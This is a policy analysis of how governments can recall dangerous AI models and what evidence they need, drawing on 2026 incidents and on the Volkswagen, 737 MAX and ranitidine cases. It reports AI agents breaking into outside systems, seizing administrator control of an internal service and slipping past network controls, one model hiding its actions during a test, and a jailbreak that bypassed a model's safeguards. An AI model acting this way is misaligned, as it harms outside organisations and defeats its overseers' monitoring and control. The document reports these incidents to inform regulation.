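The word "imminent" makes the government's task harder, because a test can show that a model is able to attack a hospital but not that someone is about to use it to do so. Evidence of a planned attack would have to come from intelligence agencies or from the developer's records of customer activity. If the law required such evidence, officials might have to leave a dangerous model online until they found an attacker. The standard would probably also exclude slower harms, such as a chatbot that encourages vulnerable people to hurt themselves.

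Anthropic's draft does have the advantage of requiring a judge's approval to take a model offline. Had it been law in June, the government would have needed to defend Amazon's findings in court. That could have been quick, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. A better law might keep this review but set a lower threshold for a short suspension, close to the EU's "serious and substantiated concern", and require stronger evidence to keep the model offline.

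### The powers Britain lacks

British law has no equivalent of Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act. The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot demand a model, a version without safeguards or a developer's test records, and ministers cannot delay a release. If AISI found that a model already on sale had dangerous capabilities, the government could only ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

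Other British laws might be used to take a chatbot off the UK market in some circumstances. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to restrict access to a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. But the regulator would have to prove a breach of data protection or online safety law, so evidence that a model could take over a company's network would not be enough.

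A minister who ordered a recall anyway would be acting without legal authority, and a British court could set the order aside without considering how dangerous the model was. Britain would have to persuade the developer to act or hope that the company applied an American or European measure to British users too. The Commons committee's proposals for access and deployment powers would change this, but Parliament would also have to decide what evidence ministers needed and how quickly a court could review it.

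### Powers, evidence and review compared

| Jurisdiction | Power | Evidence required | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: repair | Require measures to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern | Legality, proportionality and whether the evidence supports the measure |
| EU: recall | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No prior evaluation, but the measure must be necessary and appropriate | Same as for a repair; judges can also change the amount of any fine for refusal |
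| EU: emergency | Keep a model off the market temporarily | Prima facie breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Same as for a repair, with some doubt about the power itself |
| US: is-informed letter | Require a licence for foreign access, which can end all use | Officials' own judgement of the risk, with no published reasons | Mainly whether the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
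| UK | No power to recall a model for dangerous capabilities | None set | A court could set aside an order made without legal authority |

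## Acting on incidents and company reports without government tests

EU law lets the Commission recall a model it has never tested, so a regulator could in principle do without a laboratory and wait for models to fail in use. Unlike test results, real failures cannot be dismissed as the product of an unrealistic simulation. Many occurred in 2026. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into several outside organisations' systems, mostly while developers were testing or training the agents. Such evidence helps a regulator only if it arrives soon enough and is complete enough.

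### How long governments waited

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It had already failed to get unpublished data from another public body. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute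 learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

Of those 92 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew, another 29 before it sent the email, and nine more inside the Australian government. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

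A legal reporting deadline would still have left a long delay. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. If a 72-hour rule had applied in Australia, the prime minister's office could still have waited about 66 days, because a company can't report an incident until it notices it. The American rules might not have applied anyway, since no agent break-in so far has clearly met the states' definition of a critical incident.

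Brussels heard about the attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, much sooner. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into the site to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, traced the intrusion to its own test on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

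Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported their incidents to the Commission before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both accounts can be true if Benifei's "we" meant the Parliament. But OpenAI published a day after it made the connection, so the Commission cannot have known much earlier than the public.

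Sources conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident to the Commission. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report on the wiki. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived. On 18 September, however, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mentions only "an incident report", which could refer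 to either incident.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Outside researchers revealed this on 11 September, and a week later the Commission said it was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

| OpenAI incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email on 10 September; prime minister's office on 19 September |
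| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Shortly before publication on 21 July |
| German wiki | Spring | Weeks before 5 September | By 7 September, but accounts of a formal report conflict |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | By 18 September, without a formal report |

OpenAI was quickest in the case where the victim had already gone public. Google seems to have been no more forthcoming. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. These are only a few cases, and OpenAI also took longer to discover some of the less visible incidents. Still, a regulator that relies on company reports will probably hear soonest about failures that would have become public anyway.

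### How much the companies disclosed

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was useful to the people who had to repair the portal. In it, OpenAI explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and offered a briefing. A regulator considering action against the model would have needed other facts, such as which model it was and whether it had done the same thing in other runs. The passage that Information Age quotes refers only to "an OpenAI model". Two weeks after the email, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also be compromised.

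Details of the Hugging Face attack emerged over five weeks. OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings on 21 July and added a week later that the models had also used accounts on four other services. In its technical report on 26 August, it disclosed much more damaging details. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

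Most of this happened inside OpenAI's own network, so a duty to report only actual harm would not have covered it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly to include events that could have caused harm. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses immediately, a regulator could have known on 5 July that the agents had seized control of an internal system, six days before they broke into Hugging Face. But the regulator would have needed people who understood why that mattered. OpenAI had such people, and its leaders still missed the significance of the agents' messages.

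The AI Office's formal requests for more information became public in mid-October, nearly three months after OpenAI's first notice. It is not certain that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable, while Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the exemption for testing before release probably covers the attack.

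### What an incident leaves open

The attack on Hugging Face proved that current models can break into a real company that is trying to keep intruders out. Until then, a sceptic could argue that success on simulated networks meant little. A regulator deciding on a recall also needs to know how often a model carries out such attacks, whether the version on sale would do so, and whether the developer's fix works.

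Nobody outside OpenAI can say how often its agents misbehave, and OpenAI may not know either. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House in October that hundreds, or possibly tens of thousands, of incidents may have gone undetected for months (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A regulator cannot tell from a range that wide whether such incidents are rare or common.

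Even with an accurate count of incidents, someone has to choose what to divide it by to get a rate. Anthropic's search of its own hacking tests found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its wider search brought the total to four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. Neither figure gives the chance that a model will attack an outsider when it has the opportunity, because most of those transcripts probably came from runs where it had none. A planned experiment avoids this problem. When AISI's test went wrong in July, AISI could still report that models had acted against outsiders in ten of 122 runs.

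Which version of a model was involved matters even more for a recall. An internal research prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release it and has since deactivated it, so there was nothing to recall. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but in the test it ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses in its products would have detected the attack. That is plausible, but the incident alone is not enough to confirm it. A tester could check by giving Sol a similar task with the safeguards switched on.

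OpenAI's first attempt at a repair illustrates why a company's report of a fix is weak evidence. On 5 and 6 July it took the compromised service offline, withdrew the shared password that the agents had used and blocked the vulnerable routes. It restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the public internet again, and by the night of 9 July one had got past OpenAI's network controls through other weaknesses in Artifactory. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents looked for others. A team of human attackers, given a few days, might have found the same weaknesses before the tests resumed.

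### Anthropic's candid review

Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings about themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 review covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Although the models had been told that everything around them was simulated, Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

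A government that had only this review would know more about Claude's tendencies than it could learn from most short tests, because the cases came from an enormous number of runs and the models were not responding to an inspector's test. The argument for relying on company reports is therefore strongest here, and an outside check would be useful mainly for what Anthropic could not easily establish about itself.

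One such question is how many incidents the search missed. Anthropic's scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If an outside reviewer read 3,000 of those at random and found no incidents, up to one in 1,000 might still contain one by the 3/n rule, or 472,000 transcripts in total. Planting 300 transcripts of known break-ins among the real ones before the scan would be more efficient. If the scan caught every one, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it missed no more than about 1% of similar break-ins. Anthropic could run this check itself, but an outsider would have less reason to plant only break-ins that are easy to detect.

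Another question is whether the four incidents were typical. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of them, but Mythos 5 did try to conceal its actions in AISI's July test. Even if Anthropic's finding is accurate, a regulator who read only its review would have too favourable a picture of the model.

Outsiders can also help when a company disputes an allegation. The researchers who revealed the RubyGems incident said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. OpenAI's logs are probably the best evidence of what the agents did.

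OpenAI brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limited what its researchers could discuss. They are allowed to publish some findings, including those on potentially catastrophic risks, but a regulator weighing a lesser risk might need findings that the agreements keep confidential.

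### Restrictions based on visible harm

Governments have restricted chatbots quickly, without measuring what the models could do, when the harm was obvious. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited the breach, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, false statements about people and the absence of an age check. OpenAI responded by cutting off access in Italy, so the restriction became in practice a recall there, just as the June 2026 order became one worldwide. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and age checks.

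In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission both opened investigations into X that month. X limited image editing, and Indonesia and Malaysia had both restored access by early February.

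None of these authorities needed a cyber range or a version of the model without safeguards. An official could open an account to confirm that ChatGPT had no age check, and look at X to confirm that Grok would undress people in photographs. To check the fix, an official could try the forbidden request again in a few different ways, which is a kind of test but needs hardly any money or expertise.

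### Risks that show themselves too late

Waiting for incidents is therefore a reasonable policy for harms that are common, easy to see and limited in each case. Breaches of privacy and sexualised images fit this description, and GPT-4o's flattery mostly did, since many ordinary users could notice it. The victims can complain, a short delay is not usually disastrous, and a restriction still protects most of the people who would otherwise have been harmed. But even a short delay is too long for some victims, such as people whose altered photographs are already circulating.

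Agents that break into other organisations are a harder case. The 2026 incidents mostly did modest damage. They gave regulators good reasons to demand records and ask for tighter controls on companies' internal testing, but much weaker grounds for recalling a public model, because they involved prototypes or models running without their normal safeguards. The evidence also came late, and mainly from the companies that had lost control of the agents. A regulator could improve this by requiring reports of near misses and giving companies an emergency contact that is staffed at weekends. It would still need testers to find out whether the product on sale has the same fault.

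For rare and catastrophic harms, an absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose nobody has used a chatbot to make a biological weapon in the four years since ChatGPT's release. By the same 3/n reasoning, with years in place of attempts, we could be 95% confident only that the rate is no higher than three attacks every four years. The record is even weaker evidence about today's models, because for most of that time models were far less capable. The first incident might kill thousands of people before any company had a report to file. If the model had open weights, a recall could not then keep it from the next attacker, so the evidence would have to come from tests before release, whoever ran them.

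## How regulators of cars, aircraft and medicines get their evidence

An Associated Press story on ABC News contrasts AI with cars, which the US government crashes into walls with dummies inside before publishing the results. But for exhaust emissions, aircraft designs and medicines, manufacturers produce most of the evidence and regulators check some of it.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. The company runs the official emissions tests, in which the car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers. It submits the results and must disclose anything in the design that changes how the emission controls work. The EPA then repeats the tests on some cars in its own laboratory.

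Volkswagen's engineers used the published pattern to write software that recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only while it lasted. In a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department, the company admitted that from 2013 the software also checked the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel of a car on rollers. During maintenance, Volkswagen installed this feature in cars already on the road, and it told regulators that the update was an improvement.

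The EPA missed Volkswagen's cheating for about six years. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), by the EPA Office of Inspector General, lists three reasons the agency gave: diesels were a very small share of American cars, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the EPA's checks relied on the standard tests. The third reason is the most instructive. The EPA had a good laboratory, expert staff and access to the cars, but it repeated the test that Volkswagen had prepared for, so the cars passed.

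The evidence came from a project sponsored by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The council wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean, and thought that cars built to American limits would prove it. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the council paid West Virginia University about $69,000, just over a third of the budget the researchers had proposed.

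In spring 2013 Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment measuring the exhaust. They reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that one car, a Volkswagen Jetta, gave off 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and another, a Volkswagen Passat, 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed within the limit except on steep hills. Both Volkswagens passed when tested on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory.

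That contrast was more revealing than the road results alone, because a car that fails everywhere may have a worn part or a poor design. These two failed only outside the laboratory, and the researchers had found no fault codes in either. But the study didn't prove that anyone had cheated, and Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars.

Volkswagen took another 16 months to admit the real cause. During that time the California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked the company increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs that concealed the cause. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, which shows that a recall can help to hide a fault if only the manufacturer knows what the repair does.

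The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee told California officials, against supervisors' instructions, that some cars treated their exhaust differently when tested on rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and two weeks later the regulators announced violations covering roughly 482,000 cars (California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The threat was believable because the company could not sell the cars without certificates, and the regulators could withhold them without first proving fraud. The EPA later said it would not certify the 2016 diesels, according to the Congressional Research Service.

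The same threat had failed with Volkswagen's larger engines. In January 2015 California refused to approve the 2016 models with 3-litre diesels until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that they did not share the problem. On 24 March Audi's employees falsely said that they didn't, and California approved the cars the next day. After the September admission, the California Air Resources Board (2015) ran new screening tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, which showed that Audi's assurance had been false. Volkswagen denied any cheating in these engines on 2 November, but Audi conceded it 17 days later.

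In January 2016, California rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for the smaller engines. The California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan* gives as one reason that the plan lacked enough information for a technical evaluation. Volkswagen eventually agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

A week after announcing Volkswagen's violations, the EPA told manufacturers it would screen for software that cheats emissions tests, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency now varies the standard speed patterns, invents new ones and measures emissions on the road. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that the agency had caught other manufacturers with these tests. In January 2017, the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using illegal software in Jeeps and Ram trucks.

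### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design, but the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking. Boeing's employees did a large part of this work for the 737 MAX. A new system on the aircraft, called MCAS, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

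Boeing changed MCAS during development so that it could also operate at low speeds. The company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. The group left MCAS out of its report, and the manuals for American pilots did not mention it. Some FAA engineers knew about the system, but the people deciding what pilots needed to learn had a description of an earlier version.

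A 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA had airlines remind pilots how to respond if the nose kept dropping, and let the model keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It thought it could accept the risk for the months a repair would take. Few regulators have such a clear estimate of the danger when deciding on a recall.

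An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA said it had no basis to do so. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA followed that afternoon. The FAA changed its position because refined satellite tracking showed that the flight path resembled that of the Lion Air flight that had crashed earlier, and because wreckage gave information about how the aircraft was configured just after take-off.

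Neither came from a test by the FAA or from Boeing's certification work. The FAA wanted evidence linking the crashes, whereas other authorities thought two similar accidents in five months were reason enough to ground the aircraft. They were right about the danger, and their caution would have been defensible even if the two crashes had turned out to have different causes. They could close their airspace to the aircraft without American permission, so the FAA's reluctance could not keep it flying worldwide.

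Getting the aircraft back into service took far more evidence. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, after 20 months of redesign, simulator work and test flights by its own pilots. It also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. European regulators, who had relied heavily on American certification, did their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

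### Medicines

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, relies mostly on trials that drug companies design and run, but the companies must satisfy the agency that their methods are sound. According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the AI industry's power, the agency and the company agree on "end points", the results that will show whether the drug works. For a cancer drug, the end point might be survival, or a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as tumour size. The FDA can inspect trial sites, reanalyse individual patients' data, and refuse approval if the evidence is inadequate.

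A company therefore produces the evidence, but it cannot easily choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. This is a stronger check than letting an AI developer decide how to attack its own model and what to publish. In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its faults. The AI Now Institute complains that companies usually define the methods and measures themselves, and that the exercise seldom establishes whether the product works as promised.

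Even a good drug trial can miss a rare side effect, just as many failed jailbreak attempts can miss a rare weakness in an AI model. The FDA therefore collects reports from doctors and companies after approval and searches health records for signs of harm. But it has less power once a drug is on sale. It can't order a recall of most medicines, so it asks the manufacturer to carry one out.

In September 2019, for example, Valisure, an online pharmacy with its own laboratory, reported extremely high levels of NDMA, a probable cause of cancer, in the heartburn drug ranitidine, often sold as Zantac. FDA scientists found that Valisure's method had heated the samples enough to create NDMA. When they tested the drug with less heat, they found much less of it. But they kept testing and discovered that the amount could rise in storage, especially in warm conditions. In April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers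 to take all ranitidine off the market.

The FDA needed its own laboratory to establish that Valisure had found a real fault but exaggerated it. US officials needed the same kind of check on Amazon's report in June 2026.

Drug companies usually agree to voluntary recalls because refusing would be risky. The FDA can begin withdrawing a dangerous drug's approval or go to court to have the drug seized, and injured patients can sue. The AI Now Institute adds that a manufacturer will generally need the FDA's approval for its next product.

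### Auditing in nine industries

Governments tend to do more of the checking themselves where mistakes could cause severe harm. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. Public bodies were more involved where a product could seriously harm third parties, its risks were uncertain, claims about it were expensive to verify and the necessary information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few companies dominated the market. Aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants scored high on most of these measures. By contrast, private auditors check radio devices, and the government mainly checks the auditors.

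On this basis, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to run the AI tests that need deep access to a model or knowledge of dangerous subjects. Private auditors could review a company's procedures and run routine tests under public supervision, which partly supports the case for licensed private evaluators. They estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this work. With the same ratio of public staff to industry revenue as in aviation, the United States would have needed 600 to 900 people for its AI industry in 2024. The ratio for medical devices gives 100 to 200, which is still probably more than CAISI's whole staff.

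These numbers are rough, as the study notes. Revenue is a poor guide to the work involved, since one unusually capable model may need more testing than ten ordinary ones. The study also describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether auditing prevents harm.

Even a large public regulator can leave a crucial judgement to the manufacturer, as the FAA, the US aviation regulator, did with the 737 MAX. The study counts about 1,800 FAA staff in auditing work, but estimates that only about 226 of them check that designs, production and airworthiness programmes meet safety standards. About another 226 oversee manufacturers and others who do work on the FAA's behalf. The two smaller figures assume that the FAA divides its staff evenly among several tasks.

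### What carries over to AI

AI models change much faster than these products. More than two years passed between the road tests in California and the announcement of Volkswagen's violations, but the evidence was still useful because the company was still selling diesels with the software. An AI regulator that took as long would probably prove a fault in a model that hardly anyone still used. AI regulators would also need to be told about every important change to a model. Otherwise they could approve one version while the public gets another, as happened with the 737 MAX.

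Frequent releases could also give a regulator more influence. A drug company may wait years before it needs another approval, while a leading AI developer may release several models in a few months. If each model needed a certificate, the developer would have good reason to answer questions about the previous one. But American, British and EU law do not require such a certificate for frontier models, so regulators there lack the power to withhold one, which is what finally worked on Volkswagen.

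There is also no agreed measure of the harm an AI model does. Volkswagen could lie about why its cars polluted, but it could hardly dispute the legal limit of about 0.04 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Governments have no similar limit for how much a model may help with hacking. The FDA's end points are a better example to follow than an emissions limit, because officials and developers could agree in advance what to measure for a particular danger. The AI Now Institute doubts that a regulator could judge the safety and effectiveness of a general-purpose model as a whole, which is a good reason to set end points for a few grave dangers.

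A developer can switch off a hosted model in an evening, whereas Volkswagen's cars stayed legal to drive while regulators and the company argued over repairs. Taking a hosted model offline is more like grounding an airliner, but faster and easier to reverse. Every customer may also be using the same version, so a regulator can learn more from testing that version than from testing three cars. Neither advantage applies to open-weight models.

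Unpredictable tests are still worth running, although they may work less well on AI. Volkswagen's software relied on a few crude clues, so testing the car on an ordinary drive was enough to get around it. An AI model can recognise a test from much subtler signs and, unlike Volkswagen's software, may do so without having been designed to. Testers should therefore make their tests as close to ordinary use as they can.

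Outsiders also need to be able to examine products without the manufacturer's permission. An AI developer that dislikes a researcher's results can close the researcher's account, whereas Volkswagen could not take back the Jetta that researchers had tested. A law protecting good-faith testing would cost little and might give regulators their first warning of a fault. Regulators would still need their own experts to follow up the warning, as California did with Volkswagen and the FDA did with ranitidine.

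## How weak evidence changes recall decisions

An official who receives a warning like Amazon's and has no laboratory to check it can either leave the model in use while someone looks for better evidence, or take it offline first and look afterwards. In June 2026 the US government took Fable 5 offline about a day after Amazon's warning. Most of what is known about how weak evidence affects a recall comes from that case.

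### Delay

A government that can't prove its case may leave a dangerous model on sale for weeks. No AI model is known to have done serious harm during such a wait. In the nearest example, the AI Office in Brussels decided in October that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their escaped agents were insufficient, and it was still assessing the companies' formal answers in December. Most of those agents were prototypes or lacked their normal safeguards, so the wait has probably done the public little harm.

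In Washington, the delay came after the order. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that officials urged Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily, and that Amodei asked for more time and information without promising to remove it. Both positions were reasonable, because Amodei could hardly assess a threat that officials had described only by phone, and officials who thought a powerful hacking tool was openly on sale did not want to spend the weekend discussing it.

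If the government had been able to provide a reproducible test, it and Anthropic could have debated that test on Friday afternoon. Instead, Anthropic says it spent the next two weeks reviewing the report and evidence with the government and Amazon. Anthropic would have needed some of that time to train a new classifier anyway, so it is impossible to say how much sooner Fable 5, which was offline for 18 days, would have returned if the evidence had been better.

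### Orders broader than the fault

Officials who know that a safeguard has failed, but not exactly how, can't ask the developer to fix the specific gap, so they may restrict everything the fault might affect. Amazon had reported a technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5 and applied to nearly all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out, so the people who lost access were mostly Americans and friendly foreigners. Americans were affected because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

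Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed the hasty use of a "blunt instrument" on fast-moving technology and clashing personalities. Weak evidence was probably only part of the reason, since some officials reportedly wanted controls on Mythos before anyone found the bypass.

The government later showed that it could restrict access more selectively. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Officials hardly needed to understand Amazon's bypass to make that exception, and could probably have made it on the first night.

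A narrower measure for Fable 5 would have needed more technical work. The model's classifiers already pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have sent Opus 4.8 every request to look for flaws in code for a few days. This would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. Before accepting such an offer, however, the government would have had to check within hours that Amazon's technique didn't also get past the wider filter.

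About 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the order, as Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*. They argued that it deprived defenders of tools while a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, took the place of the banned models. Attackers could indeed switch to GLM-5.2, but so could defenders, who also still had Opus 4.8. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline.

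### Bargaining with a better-informed company

A developer knows how long a repair will take, what else it will break and which other weaknesses its testers have found. A government without that knowledge may demand the impossible or accept too little. In June, officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, then accepted a classifier aimed at one technique, along with several promises.

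Knowing more did not give Anthropic more bargaining power. Bove points out that the company, which investors had valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of the government switching off its models again could have hurt the sale. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle even if it was right about the bypass.

When a government can't assess a model's fault, it can agree to a settlement that doesn't address the fault. Anthropic's promises of help and earlier access for government testers were useful, but they did not make Fable 5 safer on 1 July. No laboratory can test for an "attitude fix", but one source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, such a fix might be enough, after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy".

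By 18 June the talks also covered a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Anthropic knew a great deal about jailbreaks, but it also wanted its product back. With enough testers of its own, the government could have tried the proposed framework on other companies' jailbreaks before agreeing to it.

### Exposure to legal challenge

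No court is known to have overturned an AI recall because the evidence was weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the June order stood on "very shaky legal ground", but he was criticising the powers Lutnick used, not the quality of Amazon's findings.

Evidence could have mattered if the case had been decided on free speech grounds. American courts have treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases, and a judge might extend that protection to a model's answers. The government would then normally have to show that the harm was real and that the order did not restrict much more speech than necessary. It would have struggled to show either, because the report was untested and the order covered two whole models.

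An official with little evidence also has a reason to choose a power that courts can rarely review, such as export control. There is no proof that this was the motive in June. Fortune (2026) reported that senior White House officials described the controls as a last resort. Whatever the motive, the choice meant that nobody had to defend Amazon's findings before a judge.

### Judging the repair

Fable 5 returned with the same underlying model and one new classifier. One official told Axios that the concern was what the model could do without safeguards, which the classifier did not change. If officials were instead worried about Amazon's technique, they needed to know whether similar techniques still worked. Lutnick's announcement did not make clear which concern had led to the recall. Bove reports that Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests,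 but that is not a published test that could be applied to another model.

Testing before and after the change was the right way for CAISI to judge the repair, if it used the same attacks both times. But the results are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier closed a serious gap or the gap had never been serious.

### A worked decision

Some arithmetic shows how much a second test can add. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Fable 5 or any other real model.

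Suppose leaving a dangerous model in use does nine times as much harm as recalling a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, leaving it in use has an expected harm of 9p and recalling it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Recall has the lower expected harm when 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 10%.

Officials initially think there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. Among 10,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 9,800 safe. An outside company then reports a fault. Reports of this kind flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so they would flag 160 dangerous models and 1,960 safe ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 160 out of 2,120, or about 7.5%. The report almost quadruples the officials' estimate, but a recall is still not justified.

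A government laboratory now runs its own test, which also flags 80% of dangerous models but only 5% of safe ones. Its errors are independent of those in the company's report. Of the 2,120 models, the test flags 128 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so a positive result raises the chance of danger to about 57% and justifies a recall. The test clears 32 dangerous models and 1,862 safe ones, so a negative result lowers the chance to about 1.7%.

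Without the test, officials would leave all 2,120 models in use. If recalling one safe model costs one unit, leaving the 160 dangerous models in use would cost 1,440 units, or nine units each. With the test, officials would wrongly recall 98 safe models and leave 32 dangerous ones in use, at a total cost of 386 units. The test would therefore save about half a unit per model. If a mistaken recall cost $100 million, that saving would be nearly $50 million per model, more than half of what IFP estimates a fully equipped CAISI would cost for a year.

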